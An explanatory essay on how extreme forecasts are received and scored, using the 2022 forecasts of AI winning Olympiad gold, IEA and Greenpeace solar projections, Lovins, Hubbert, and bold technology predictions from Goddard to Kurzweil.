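# Why correct but extreme forecasts are discounted, and what this means for AI forecasting

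## What makes a forecast extreme, and what does it mean to discount one?

An extreme forecast is one that lies far from what most informed people expect at the time. Discounting it means giving it less weight for that reason, rightly or wrongly. In 2022, for example, superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave a 2.3% probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university mathematicians. Domain experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*). AI reached that level in July 2025, when an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, as graded by the contest's own coordinators (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of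 Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025).

"Extreme" can mean two things here. It can describe a forecast about an unusual outcome, such as a 2022 forecast about whether an AI would win a gold medal within three years. It can also describe a probability far from other people's, even for an ordinary event. Someone who gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow when every weather service gives 5% is making an extreme forecast in this second sense. If everyone gives a wild outcome a 2% chance, their forecasts are extreme only in the first sense.

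Whether two forecasts are far apart depends on how the distance is measured. The two Olympiad forecasts, 2.3% and 8.6%, differ by 6.3 percentage points. So do 50% and 56.3%, which most people would treat as the same opinion. But 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%, and that ratio matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast. Suppose a ticket costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if AI wins the gold. Someone who believes 8.6% should buy it, and someone who believes 2.3% should sell it.

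Neither group thought the medal was likely. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and even Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16%, which *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records for a related wager, meant "probably not". The experts' forecast was still the better of the two group forecasts, because it put more probability on what then happened. People find this hard to keep in mind. The blog essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) recalls that the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance just before the 2016 election, and that most readers took this to mean Trump would lose. The essay defends Silver's number as close to the best anyone could have done. One reader, Mitch Lindgren, objected that even this defence implied the forecast was wrong, and asked what the number should have been instead. The essay advises acting on the probability, and argues that a 10% chance of a devastating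 pandemic should have been the headline in February 2020.

### Measuring a probability forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, or spreads probability over a range of possible values. The Olympiad question took the second form, since it asked when AI would first win gold. The 2.3% was the probability the superforecasters gave to the early dates, which were in the tail (the unlikely far end) of their distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that for some other questions in the same tournament, participants gave five points of their distribution, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A person whose 95th percentile for some cost is $10 has a 5% tail above $10.

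The consensus is the central forecast of a group, usually the median. If five people give an event 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 30%, the median is 3%, while the mean is 8.2% because the 30% answer pulls it up.

A base rate is how often events or claims of a given kind have turned out true in the past. About 8% of Olympiad contestants win gold, so 8% is the starting estimate for a contestant about whom nothing else is known. In 2022 it was much harder to choose the right "kind" for an AI system, because it was not a random draw from a pool of teenage mathematicians. A forecaster might have asked how often AI systems reach a named milestone within three years, or how often any technology does. Two careful people can disagree widely because they picked different base rates.

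Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 10% chance, about five should happen. A single event can't settle whether a forecaster is calibrated. With good calibration, events given an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve tries, and events given 2.3% about once in forty-three.

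Statisticians mostly score individual forecasts with one of two rules, and lower scores are better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. The log score, which *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives for yes-or-no events, is −log(p) if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the experts' log score is −log(0.086) = 2.45.

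| Forecast | Brier, medal | Brier, no medal | Log, medal | Log, no medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |

Had there been no medal, the superforecasters would have scored better, though by a much smaller margin.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the log score using the product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to everything that happened, treating the events as independent. Ranking people by log score is the same as ranking them by this product. For example, someone who gave 50% to one event and 8.6% to another, both of which occurred, gave 4.3% to the pair. If they had given the second event 2.3% instead, the product would be 1.15%.

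Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the formal definition. Suppose a forecaster believes 8.6% but announces 2.3% to stay near her colleagues. By her own estimate, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.0786 to 0.0826. This loss is the square of the difference between the two probabilities, 0.063², or about 0.004, so honesty improves her expected score only slightly in this case.

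A score means little without something to compare it with. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, another blog essay, notes that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. To rank forecasters, we have to compare their scores on the same questions.

### Four ways of discounting

In the earlier example of the group of five, a listener who starts at the consensus of 3% has to decide what to do with the forecast of 30%.

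She can ignore it and stay at 3%. She can also shrink it towards the consensus, which means moving part of the way. Psychologists measure both responses with one quantity, the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Zero means the listener ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A listener who treated the 30% forecast like that would end up at about 12%, 13% or 16%. The comparison is loose because the experiments asked for many kinds of numerical estimates, such as the distance between two cities, and seldom resembled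 a public argument about the future.

An average weight can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by the psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that a mean weight may come from a mixture of strategies. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the mean weight is 0.3, even though nobody moved partway toward the advice.

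People generally give less weight to advice that is further from their own estimate, but a heavily discounted forecast can still move them more than a closer one would. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*) found that people gave a smaller share of weight to advice that was very far from their own first estimate, and also to advice that was very near it. The absolute size of the adjustment kept growing with distance. In a made-up example, a listener who gives 40% weight to a forecast 5 points from their own moves 2 points, while one who gives 20% weight to a forecast 30 points away moves 6.

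Someone who combines forecasts can also drop the outlier from the average. Dropping both the lowest and highest of the five answers, 1% and 30%, lowers the mean from 8.2% to 3.3%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes a version of this, called exterior trimming, because a plain average of diverse forecasts tends to be underconfident and trimming improves its calibration. This reason doesn't depend on the character of the people who gave the extreme forecasts.

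People also trim informally. Schultze and colleagues describe earlier work by Ilan Yaniv and Maxim Milyavsky in which participants seemed to disregard the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) studied an opinion that stood apart from several others, instead of from the listener's own view, and found that people discounted it by default. Feedback easily strengthened this tendency but less easily undid it.

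The last way to discount a forecast is to explain it by the forecaster's motives, such as selling solar panels, needing funding or enjoying attention. This explains why someone would say 30% even if 30% isn't a sensible number, and the listener can reuse the explanation on everything else that person forecasts. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes how people come to see others as biased. They assume that they see the world as it is, so they expect any objective person to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they first suspect that the person is missing information. If the person turns out to have the same facts, they conclude that the person is biased.

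Pronin also reports that the impression of bias grows with disagreement. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American students who considered a range of possible responses to terrorism saw more bias in fellow students the further those students' views were from their own. Motives still matter, since a person who sells solar panels does have a stake in the forecast. But if disagreement alone is enough to create an impression of bias, extreme forecasters will be accused of bias whether or not they have a stake, and a third party can learn very little from the accusation alone.

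### Selection by outcome

Arguments against discounting usually rest on examples of wild forecasts that experts laughed at but that came true. These examples are unreliable because people choose them after they know the outcome.

Stories of extreme forecasts that came true don't show how often such forecasts are right, because they leave out how many were made. Suppose fifty extreme forecasts from some decade came true and became famous. If forecasters made 100 extreme forecasts in that decade, half were right, and listeners were foolish to dismiss them. If forecasters made 10,000, only 0.5% were right, and dismissing them was sensible. Collecting more success stories doesn't help, and neither does collecting famous failures, which also leave out the total.

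The missing cases can be hard to find even for someone who wants to count them. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* praises Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist and journalist, for urging people in February 2020 to prepare for the coronavirus. It also discusses her 2014 article on Ebola, which gave much the same warnings and cited an official projection of a million cases by the end of that year. There were about 30,000. The essay's author found the Ebola article by chance, through a blog post about the Mongol Empire, and would otherwise have included only the warning that proved correct.

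The Olympiad figures are open to the same charge, because they are interesting largely because AI won the gold. The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on that question but worse on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had nearly identical accuracy across all the short-run questions. The bolder group would therefore look better or worse than the other depending on which of these two questions someone quoted. A tournament avoids this problem by fixing the list of questions before anyone knows the answers and then counting all of them.

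### Being right and being well founded

A forecast is right, or at least leans the right way, if the event turns out as the forecaster thought likely. It is well founded if the evidence available at the time supported the probability she gave. A forecast can be right without being well founded. Suppose one person gives a six a probability of one in six on the roll of a fair die, another says a six is certain, and a six comes up. The second person gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first gets 0.69. If they repeat these forecasts over many rolls, the first person will average 0.14 and the second 0.83, but nobody can see that from one roll.

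The true probability behind a real forecast is rarely known, so a single outcome is only limited evidence about whether the forecast was right. Suppose someone thought 2.3% and 8.6% were equally likely to be the right probability for the Olympiad. After the medal, she should put about 79% on the higher figure (0.086 divided by the sum of 0.086 and 0.023). That is a real shift, but it still leaves about a one in five chance that the superforecasters had judged the evidence correctly and something unlikely happened.

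A forecast can also lean the wrong way for good reasons. On February 6, 2020, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the coronavirus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still could, and she advised readers to stock up on food and supplies. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* counts her main sentence as a wrong prediction and her handling of the uncertainty as exemplary. The essay is less settled about the superforecasters, who on February 20 gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which there were. It treats their miss as a sign of how hard the question was, but later questions whether anyone could defend a chance below 10% for a disaster outside China when Wuhan was already under lockdown. The two questions are not quite the same, so both judgments may stand, but it isn't obvious that 3% was well founded just because good forecasters gave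 it.

Hindsight bias complicates any attempt to settle such a case afterwards. People tend to judge an event as having been more likely once they know it happened, and Pronin notes that they do not recognise this bias in themselves. Someone who reads Piper's article today knows about the pandemic, and will find her "probably not" less plausible than a reader did that February.

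## Which extreme energy forecasts came true, and how were they received?

Solar power is the best documented case. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes solar projections every year. Environmental groups have published much higher ones, and both can be compared with what happened. Two older American forecasts also came true, at least in part: Amory Lovins's 1976 scenario of low energy demand and M. King Hubbert's 1956 date for a peak in US oil production. All three cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can't be used to estimate how often extreme forecasts come true, but they do show who doubted the forecasts and whether the doubts were reasonable at the time.

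### Solar projections and actual capacity

At the end of 2000 the world had about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels, roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor. Greenpeace's *Solar Generation* (2001), written with the European solar industry's trade association, described a scenario in which this grew to 207 GW by 2020. This 170-fold increase required growth of about 29% a year for twenty years, after which solar would still supply only 1% of the world's electricity. The world had 402 GW by the end of 2017.

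The table compares three editions of the IEA's main long-range report, the annual *World Energy Outlook*, with what happened. The first three rows draw on DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) and pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The last row comes from a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland.

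| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 85 GW of total capacity in 2017 | 402 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW of total capacity in 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035 | A record 55 to 60 GW expected in 2015 alone; 98.9 GW added in 2017 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peak at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 |

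The 2022 row is surprising because that scenario was supposed to be ambitious. It describes a path to net zero emissions by 2050, yet within two years the world had nearly matched the scenario's highest rate of solar building.

Greenpeace's solar forecasts were also too low. Its report *Solar Generation* (2010) lists the forecasts from earlier editions. For 2009, the 2001 edition forecast 2.2 GW of new panels and the 2008 edition forecast 5.2 GW, but the actual figure was 7.2 GW. The report claims that the market had exceeded its predictions every year, which is almost true, but the 2006 edition's forecasts for 2006 and 2007 were too high.

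Greenpeace's later scenarios also underestimated solar power. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) found that the scenarios from 2007 to 2010 all projected that solar growth would slow to between 24% and 32% a year, but actual growth was faster. A comparison by Meister Consultants Group, described in CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015), put actual solar capacity at nearly double Greenpeace's 2010 scenario, so even someone who fully believed Greenpeace would have expected too little solar power. The same scenario was almost exactly right about wind.

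### The effect of a wrong growth rate

According to Creutzig, the IEA assumed growth of between 16% and 32% a year for the period from 1998 to 2010, while the actual average was 38%. He illustrates the consequences by comparing 38% with half that rate. Over ten years:

1.19¹⁰ ≈ 5.7  and  1.38¹⁰ ≈ 25

Capacity that grows 19% a year doubles about every four years and reaches about 6 times its starting level in a decade. At 38% a year, it doubles about every 26 months and reaches 25 times its starting level in the same period.

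The gap between the faster and slower growth paths is hard to notice early on. After one year the faster path is only 16% higher, which a modeller could easily attribute to an unusually good year in Germany. After five years it is about twice as high as the slower one. A modeller who updates the starting point every year but keeps the same growth rate will only ever see the one-year gap, and may never feel much pressure to change the rate. The IEA used computer models, so people's difficulty in judging exponential growth intuitively can't be the whole explanation.

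### How the models produced the error

The IEA's long-range projections mostly had yearly solar additions staying flat. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that overlays successive IEA outlooks on the actual figures. In each edition, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then drew a nearly horizontal line from there.

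Koomey points out that projecting constant annual solar additions contradicts what engineers know about mass-produced goods. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubles, the cost per panel falls by 20% to 25%. If the world starts with 400 GW and adds 100 GW a year for twenty years, which is close to what the IEA projected in 2017 and 2018, the total grows sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. At 23% per doubling, the cost per panel would fall by half. The projection therefore implies that annual purchases would stay flat even as panels became half as expensive.

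Critics also said the IEA's cost figures were too high. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, quotes Breyer's estimate that the agency overstated the cost of building plants by 20% to 30%. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, told Evans that the IEA assumed solar costs would fall 4% a year, while he expected 5% to 10%. Creutzig adds that energy models generally underestimated the costs of competing technologies. The models also reduced a complex mix of subsidies and mandates to something like a single carbon price, and they left out households that would pay extra for panels on their own roofs.

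Some models also contain explicit limits on how much wind or solar power a grid can take. Koomey suspects, but doesn't show, that the IEA's model had such limits. In 1999 he and his colleagues examined the US government's main energy model and, as he recalls, found three layers of arbitrary limits that held wind power back even when they added a high carbon tax. Such a limit can be a sensible precaution when nobody has run a grid with much wind power on it. But it stays in the model after the evidence has changed, and readers of the published projection can't see it.

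In its 2020 outlook, the IEA changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, which raised its long-range projections considerably. Six months later it raised its short-term forecast for wind and solar by another 25%, partly because more developers in China than expected were building without subsidies (Evans, 2021, *'Exceptional new normal'*).

### The IEA's defence

The IEA's standard answer to this is that its outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", as its spokesperson Jon Custer told DW. By this reasoning, a scenario shows what would follow from certain policies, and it was not wrong if governments then adopt stronger ones. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, made the same argument in 2015, in remarks quoted by pv magazine. He said the IEA bases its numbers on current government support and changes them when that support changes.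 He added that its projections for wind and hydropower had been accurate, that solar was only about 0.1% of the world's energy, and that the solar numbers in the agency's climate-driven scenario were "on the dot".

This is partly fair. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity and China's industrial policy drove much of the growth, and a projection that assumes no new policies can't include them. Greenpeace deserves somewhat less credit for the same reason, because its 2001 scenario also depended on governments doing what it recommended.

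But the defence doesn't fit the record very well, because the IEA made the same mistake in its five-year outlook for renewables, which it does call a forecast. In 2015 the world added a record 153 GW of renewable capacity of all kinds. The following year, Evans reports, the IEA forecast 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. By then it had also begun to publish an "accelerated case" with 29% more growth, in case its main forecast was wrong again.

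Koomey also objects that if policy drove the past growth, keeping those policies in place should keep the growth going. The IEA's central scenario at the time assumed that governments would renew their policies as they expired, so it isn't clear why growth should stop in the first year of every projection.

Solar additions also far exceeded the IEA scenarios that assumed strong climate policy, according to the policy writer Pielke in *Hits and Misses*. He used data from Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who compared every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. His conclusion is the opposite of what Birol said about those scenarios. Breyer is a long-standing critic of the IEA and an advocate of fully renewable energy, but Pielke, who has quite different views on climate policy, draws the same conclusion from the data, which makes it more credible.

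The same study found that the IEA had projected total energy demand well. Pielke says actual demand closely matched the policy-based scenarios except during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The IEA could be wrong about solar by a factor of five and still get the total right because solar supplied a tiny part of it. Total demand also changes slowly and in a nearly straight line, which suits a method that extends the recent past. A user who checked the outlook's record on total demand would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have been badly misled about solar.

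Some critics have suggested that politics influenced the IEA's forecasts. Hans-Josef Fell, a former member of the German parliament who leads the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the IEA serves governments committed to fossil fuels. Sven Teske, who led the work on Greenpeace's scenarios, said he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the IEA's scenarios was "basically dictated". The IEA's 2010 outlook projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by 2017, over 110 GW too much. But Teske's evidence is hearsay, and he worked on competing scenarios. Models that underestimated nuclear costs would also produce this error.

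### Was it reasonable to doubt Greenpeace?

People who ignored Greenpeace's numbers had two reasons. Motherboard's *Guess Who Accurately Predicted the Explosion of the Clean Energy Market* says that policymakers in Washington tended to disregard the group's analysis because it was an activist organisation, known for climbing coal plants and oil platforms. CleanTechnica reports the second reason, which was that the scenarios assumed large changes in policy and business that nobody had yet made.

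Both were decent reasons in 2001. Greenpeace wanted solar to succeed, its co-author represented companies that sold solar panels, and very few technologies grow by 29% a year for two decades. Enthusiasm for clean energy also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and Greenpeace did worse on oil than on solar. AirClim's *New Energy [R]Evolution Scenario from Greenpeace* notes that when oil was $45 a barrel, the group assumed it would reach $106 by 2020.

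By 2010 there was much less reason to ignore Greenpeace's solar forecasts. Nine years of them were public, and nearly all had been too low, which is the opposite of what you would expect from an organisation exaggerating for effect. Teske told Motherboard that his team asked solar and wind companies about their order books for the next three to five years, then extrapolated for another five. This was better information than a general trend, and it came from the industry contacts that made Greenpeace look biased.

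Teske also said that everything beyond the first ten years was "simply a political statement". A careful reader would therefore have taken the first decade of a Greenpeace scenario seriously and given little weight to the rest. But Greenpeace drew both parts as one continuous line, and few readers seem to have distinguished them.

### Solar in 2025 and 2026

The IEA has repeatedly forecast that annual solar additions would stop growing, and 2025 may be the first year to fit that forecast. Estimates of the capacity added that year differ by about 10%. The IEA put it at 605 GW in April 2026, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and later at 634 GW. The trade body SolarPower Europe counts 664 GW, which took the world total above 3,000 GW, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity*. Solar now supplies over 8% of the world's electricity.

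Forecasters expect the world to add less solar capacity in 2026 than in 2025. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, a drop of 14% and the first in more than a decade. The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast in August. SolarPower Europe estimated 612 GW in June, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The main cause is that China now makes solar and wind producers sell their electricity on the open market, at far lower prices than before. This supports the IEA's view that policy matters a great deal, even for a technology that is already cheap.

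The agency expects growth to resume slowly in 2027, with 632 GW added in 2030, about the same as in 2025. Its 2025 outlook projected that additions would average 540 GW a year until 2035, and stall near their 2024 level if governments adopt no new policies, because grids struggle to absorb so much solar power (pv magazine gives both figures). Lopez, Keiner and Breyer instead expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s.

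The IEA's frequent errors alone don't justify siding with the second group. Evans pointed out in 2016 that new technologies tend to follow an S-shaped curve, in which exponential growth eventually gives way to steady growth, so the flat forecast could one day be right. BloombergNEF also now sees several large markets nearing saturation, with solar plants having to switch off for more hours. But one bad year doesn't vindicate the IEA either, because a forecaster who predicts every year that growth is about to stop deserves little credit for eventually being right.

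### Lovins and American energy demand

In October 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins, then 28, published the essay *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* in *Foreign Affairs*. He contrasted two futures for the United States. The country could follow a "hard path" and build many large coal and nuclear plants to meet fast-growing demand. Or it could follow a "soft path", using energy much more efficiently and shifting gradually to small-scale renewable sources, while burning fossil fuels more cleanly in the meantime.

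In 1976 the United States used about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). Official projections made in the first half of the 1970s mostly put use in 2000 between about 120 and 160 quads, and some were higher. In Lovins's soft path, demand levelled off at roughly 95 quads around 2000 and then declined. Actual use in 2000 was about 99 quads, and the economy was more than twice as large as in 1976.

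The essay provoked a long public dispute. Critics published a volume of essays against it in 1977, and Lovins defended it before the US Senate. The main economic objection was that energy use and economic output rise together, so a country with flat energy demand would have a stagnant economy. Engineers also doubted that small renewable systems could do what Lovins expected of them.

Two decades of data supported the first objection. American energy use and economic output grew nearly in step between 1950 and 1973. But energy was cheap throughout that period, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which made the historical link weaker evidence about the future than it looked. Lovins also had specific engineering reasons to think that buildings, cars and factories could do the same work with less energy. A fair-minded critic in 1976 could have doubted his figure of 95 quads,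 but had no good grounds for treating 125 as a safe lower limit.

Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed this generation of forecasts in *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002). They found that most long-range forecasts of US energy use in 2000 were too high, mainly because forecasters did not foresee how much more efficient the economy would become after the oil embargoes. They also found that forecasters had consistently understated their uncertainty. This second finding matters more for judging outliers, because official ranges as wide as the evidence justified would have included Lovins's number as an unlikely but respectable possibility.

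The engineers who doubted Lovins's forecast for renewables were right. He expected soft technologies to supply about a third of American energy by 2000, but all renewable sources together supplied about 6%, mostly from large dams and burning wood, which owed little to his programme. His forecast of total demand was within 5%, but he overestimated the share from soft technologies by a factor of at least five. The essay presented both forecasts as parts of one vision, so anyone who accepted or rejected it as a whole was wrong about one of them.

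### Hubbert and the American oil peak

In March 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that US oil production would peak within about 15 years. Most of the industry was used to production that rose almost every year.

Production of a finite resource starts at zero, rises, and eventually returns to zero, and the area under the curve equals the total amount ever extracted. Hubbert took the production record so far, assumed a total for the country excluding Alaska, and drew a bell-shaped curve that enclosed the right area. The curve peaked around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. A third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years because production was growing so fast that it would soon use up the difference. His critics therefore could not defend their position by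 arguing that he had slightly underestimated reserves.

The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, who worked with Hubbert at Shell, later recalled that the company's head office was on the phone with Hubbert until minutes before the talk, asking him to withdraw the prediction. The more serious opposition came from the US Geological Survey. In the early 1960s its geologist A. D. Zapp estimated the country's total oil at 590 billion barrels, nearly three times Hubbert's higher figure. Zapp assumed that each new foot of drilling would find about as much oil as earlier drilling had.

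It was reasonable to doubt Hubbert's forecast in 1956, because experts had predicted before, notably around 1920, that American oil would soon run out, and new discoveries had proved them wrong each time. The doubts became harder to defend during the 1960s, because Hubbert showed that the oil found per foot drilled had fallen steeply since the 1930s. This contradicted Zapp's central assumption that it would stay roughly constant. US production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day.

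US oil production peaked at about 3.5 billion barrels a year, above the 3 billion on Hubbert's curve, but he became famous for getting the date right. His forecast for the whole world was much less accurate. In the same 1956 paper, he predicted that global production would peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production in 2000 was about twice that and still rising.

Hubbert's US forecast held up well for almost four decades, and production fell to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Then companies learned to combine horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale by cracking the rock under high pressure. US production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Total extraction is also well past the 200 billion barrels that Hubbert considered a generous upper estimate.

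Hubbert's critics argued that better technology would increase the total amount of recoverable oil, and they were eventually right. But their argument didn't help anyone plan for the 1970s, when the United States became heavily dependent on imported oil at just the time Hubbert's curve implied. In 1975, his forecast would have ranked among the best in the industry's history, but by 2018 technology had overturned the fixed limit it assumed.

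## How have bold forecasts about other technologies fared?

Researchers have scored several large collections of old technology forecasts, and in most of them somewhat under half came true. Forecasts about computing did best. Famous stories about ridiculed visionaries give a different impression, but some are partly wrong. Robert Goddard's moon rocket drew more curiosity than contempt, hardly anyone saw Leo Szilard's plan for a nuclear chain reaction, and Gordon Moore's forecast about computer chips attracted little notice at first.

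### Goddard, Szilard and Moore

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution publicised a treatise in which Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University, calculated that an unmanned rocket with several stages could reach the moon. Two days later the *New York Times* wrote in an editorial that Goddard "seems to lack the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools", because it believed a rocket in space would have nothing to push against.

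A rocket moves by throwing exhaust gas backwards, so it needs no air. Goddard had demonstrated this in 1916 by running a rocket in a vacuum, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* recounts. The editorial writer could have read about the experiment in the treatise he was mocking. The *Times* published its correction on July 17, 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the moon.

The editorial was also less dismissive than its reputation suggests. In the opening, reprinted in *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums*, the writer called the rocket "practicable, and therefore promising" for exploring the upper atmosphere. In the closing lines, reproduced on the blog We Love Garrett Reisman (2008), the writer conceded that a rocket might reach the moon if it left the atmosphere fast enough. The writer doubted that it could carry enough explosive to make a flash visible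 from Earth.

Most other newspapers were very curious, and over the years more than 100 people volunteered to ride in Goddard's rocket. He complained to reporters that he could work faster with "less volunteering and more real support". He had received $5,000 from the Smithsonian in 1917, and the industrialist Daniel Guggenheim later paid for his research station in New Mexico.

Szilard had his idea in London in September 1933, after reading about a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called talk of power from atoms "moonshine". Rutherford had a sound argument. Physicists split atoms by firing protons at them, and accelerating the protons took much more energy than the splitting released, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

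But Rutherford's argument covered only one method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more without an accelerator supplying the energy. In *England 1933*, he recalls that he had already read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs but hadn't thought it might come true.

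Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, or whether any could. His 1934 patent application mostly described reactions in beryllium and carbon that relied on particles made of two neutrons, and the device would not have worked. At his request, the British patent office kept the patent secret until 1949, so few people could dismiss it. A physicist who saw it in 1934 would have been right to doubt that the device would work as written.

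The idea became much more plausible once German chemists discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons. Even then, Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. In December 1942, Fermi led the team that started the first reactor.

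Moore's forecast was the most precise of the three. He was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) in a trade magazine. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, up to the point where defects ruined too many chips. Moore tracked the number of components at which the cost was lowest. He drew a line through five such numbers from 1959 to 1964, according to a timeline entry, the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and found that the number doubled every year. Chips then held about 60 components, so ten more doublings gave:

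64 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 65,000 components by 1975

In his 1975 speech *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore used a memory chip with 16,384 bits as that year's data point. A memory chip needs at least one component per bit, so his forecast was at most four times the actual number, after the number of components per chip had risen several hundredfold. He also lowered his forecast for later years to a doubling every two years.

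There is little sign that anyone ridiculed the article. The Caltech professor Carver Mead named the trend "Moore's Law" years later, and according to the abstract of a 2006 reprint, it then became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip makers planned their products around the doubling because they expected competitors to keep up with it. The trend's later success is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than its success in the first ten years.

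### Bold forecasts that failed

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". His son later said that Strauss meant nuclear fusion, on which the commission was secretly working, but most listeners took him to mean ordinary reactors. People were right to discount his forecast. Many engineers building those reactors hoped at best to match the price of coal. They knew that even if uranium were free, someone would have to pay for the plant and the power lines.

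Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had much better credentials. They had recently helped write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from a well-known logic textbook. In November 1957 they forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs.

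In 1967 the best chess program played like an ordinary club amateur. In 1996 a program settled a mathematical conjecture from the 1930s, and in 1997 a computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match. Simon and Newell were right that computers could do these things, but they expected them about thirty years too early. They had a working program and a theory of problem solving but, unlike Moore, no series of measurements showing how fast chess programs were improving.

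In 2001 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He based this on a claimed trend, a gain of "almost a half a year every year". The software engineer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of many futurists, points out that the gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, and life expectancy was rising at a nearly constant rate. American life expectancy rose by less than two years over the decade, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

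Pessimists have made similar mistakes. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Higher-yielding wheat and rice helped prevent this. Luu notes that Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in a later edition.

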